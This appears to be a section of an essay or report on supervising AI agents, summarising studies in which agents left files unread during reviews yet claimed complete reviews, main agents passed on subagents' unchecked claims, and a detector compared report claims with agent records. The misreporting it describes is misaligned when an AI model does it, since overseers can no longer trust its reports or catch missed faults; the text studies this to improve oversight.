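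When a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). The times leave out the gaps before each of the user's messages, so the total time the user spent is unknown. The figures also cover only problems that somebody noticed.

Reviewing files for faults is a harder test, because an agent can easily stop early. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five such tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Every set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's record contained even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs.

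In 53 per cent of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27 per cent it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The final report was therefore misleading in 55 per cent of all runs. Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the faults, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent.

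Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users knew there was more to check. A supervisor cannot tell from a summary whether a claim of completeness is true.

These rates are not a reliable guide to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by trying them on one company's models. Yang and colleagues' sample is a better guide to how often ordinary reports mislead, although it covers only coding. Both studies suggest that a supervisor who reads only final reports will miss a substantial number of problems.

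### Agents that check other agents

One way to reduce the checking is to have other agents do it first. Before a colleague sees his code, Duthu has a different model read the changes and starts new agents to criticise them without knowing how the first agent reasoned. He says he can't yet prove that the agents catch what a careful human reviewer would.

The experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents reviewed files, gives a reason to doubt that summaries let one person supervise more agents. A reviewing agent may report that it found no faults without having opened the file that contains one. Agents reported a planted fault 83 per cent of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, compared with 2 per cent when they had not. A supervisor would therefore learn more from a list of the files an agent opened than from its statement that the review was complete.

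In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs, or forbade them to. Requiring subagents made it more likely that the agents would between them open every file, but it did not improve the final reports. When a review was still incomplete, between 83 and 100 per cent of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. A main agent with subagents resembles a staff officer who summarises other people's reports, and uncertainty absorption can occur in both cases. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

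Checking reports against records works better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into separate claims, looks for evidence for each one in the agent's record, and flags those the record does not support. They compared it with the same model, GPT-6 Astra, when they simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The published accuracy rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful:

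| Result (calculated from the published rates) | Simple request | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 288 | 420 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 195 | 63 |
| False alarms | 78 | 42 |

The same research team designed the detector and judged which claims were unfaithful, so the detector may do less well when measured against other people's judgements. It also checks only whether a report matches the record, so an agent that accurately reports a bad design would pass.

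The detector could still save a supervisor a lot of work. The reports contained nearly six claims each, and the detector flagged just over one per report. Suppose each report covers one request, checking a claim takes a minute, and replying takes half a minute. If each agent works for 4.3 minutes at a time, a supervisor could handle 1.7 agents by checking every claim, or 3.6 by checking only the flagged ones. Checking only the flagged claims would let through about one unfaithful claim in eight.
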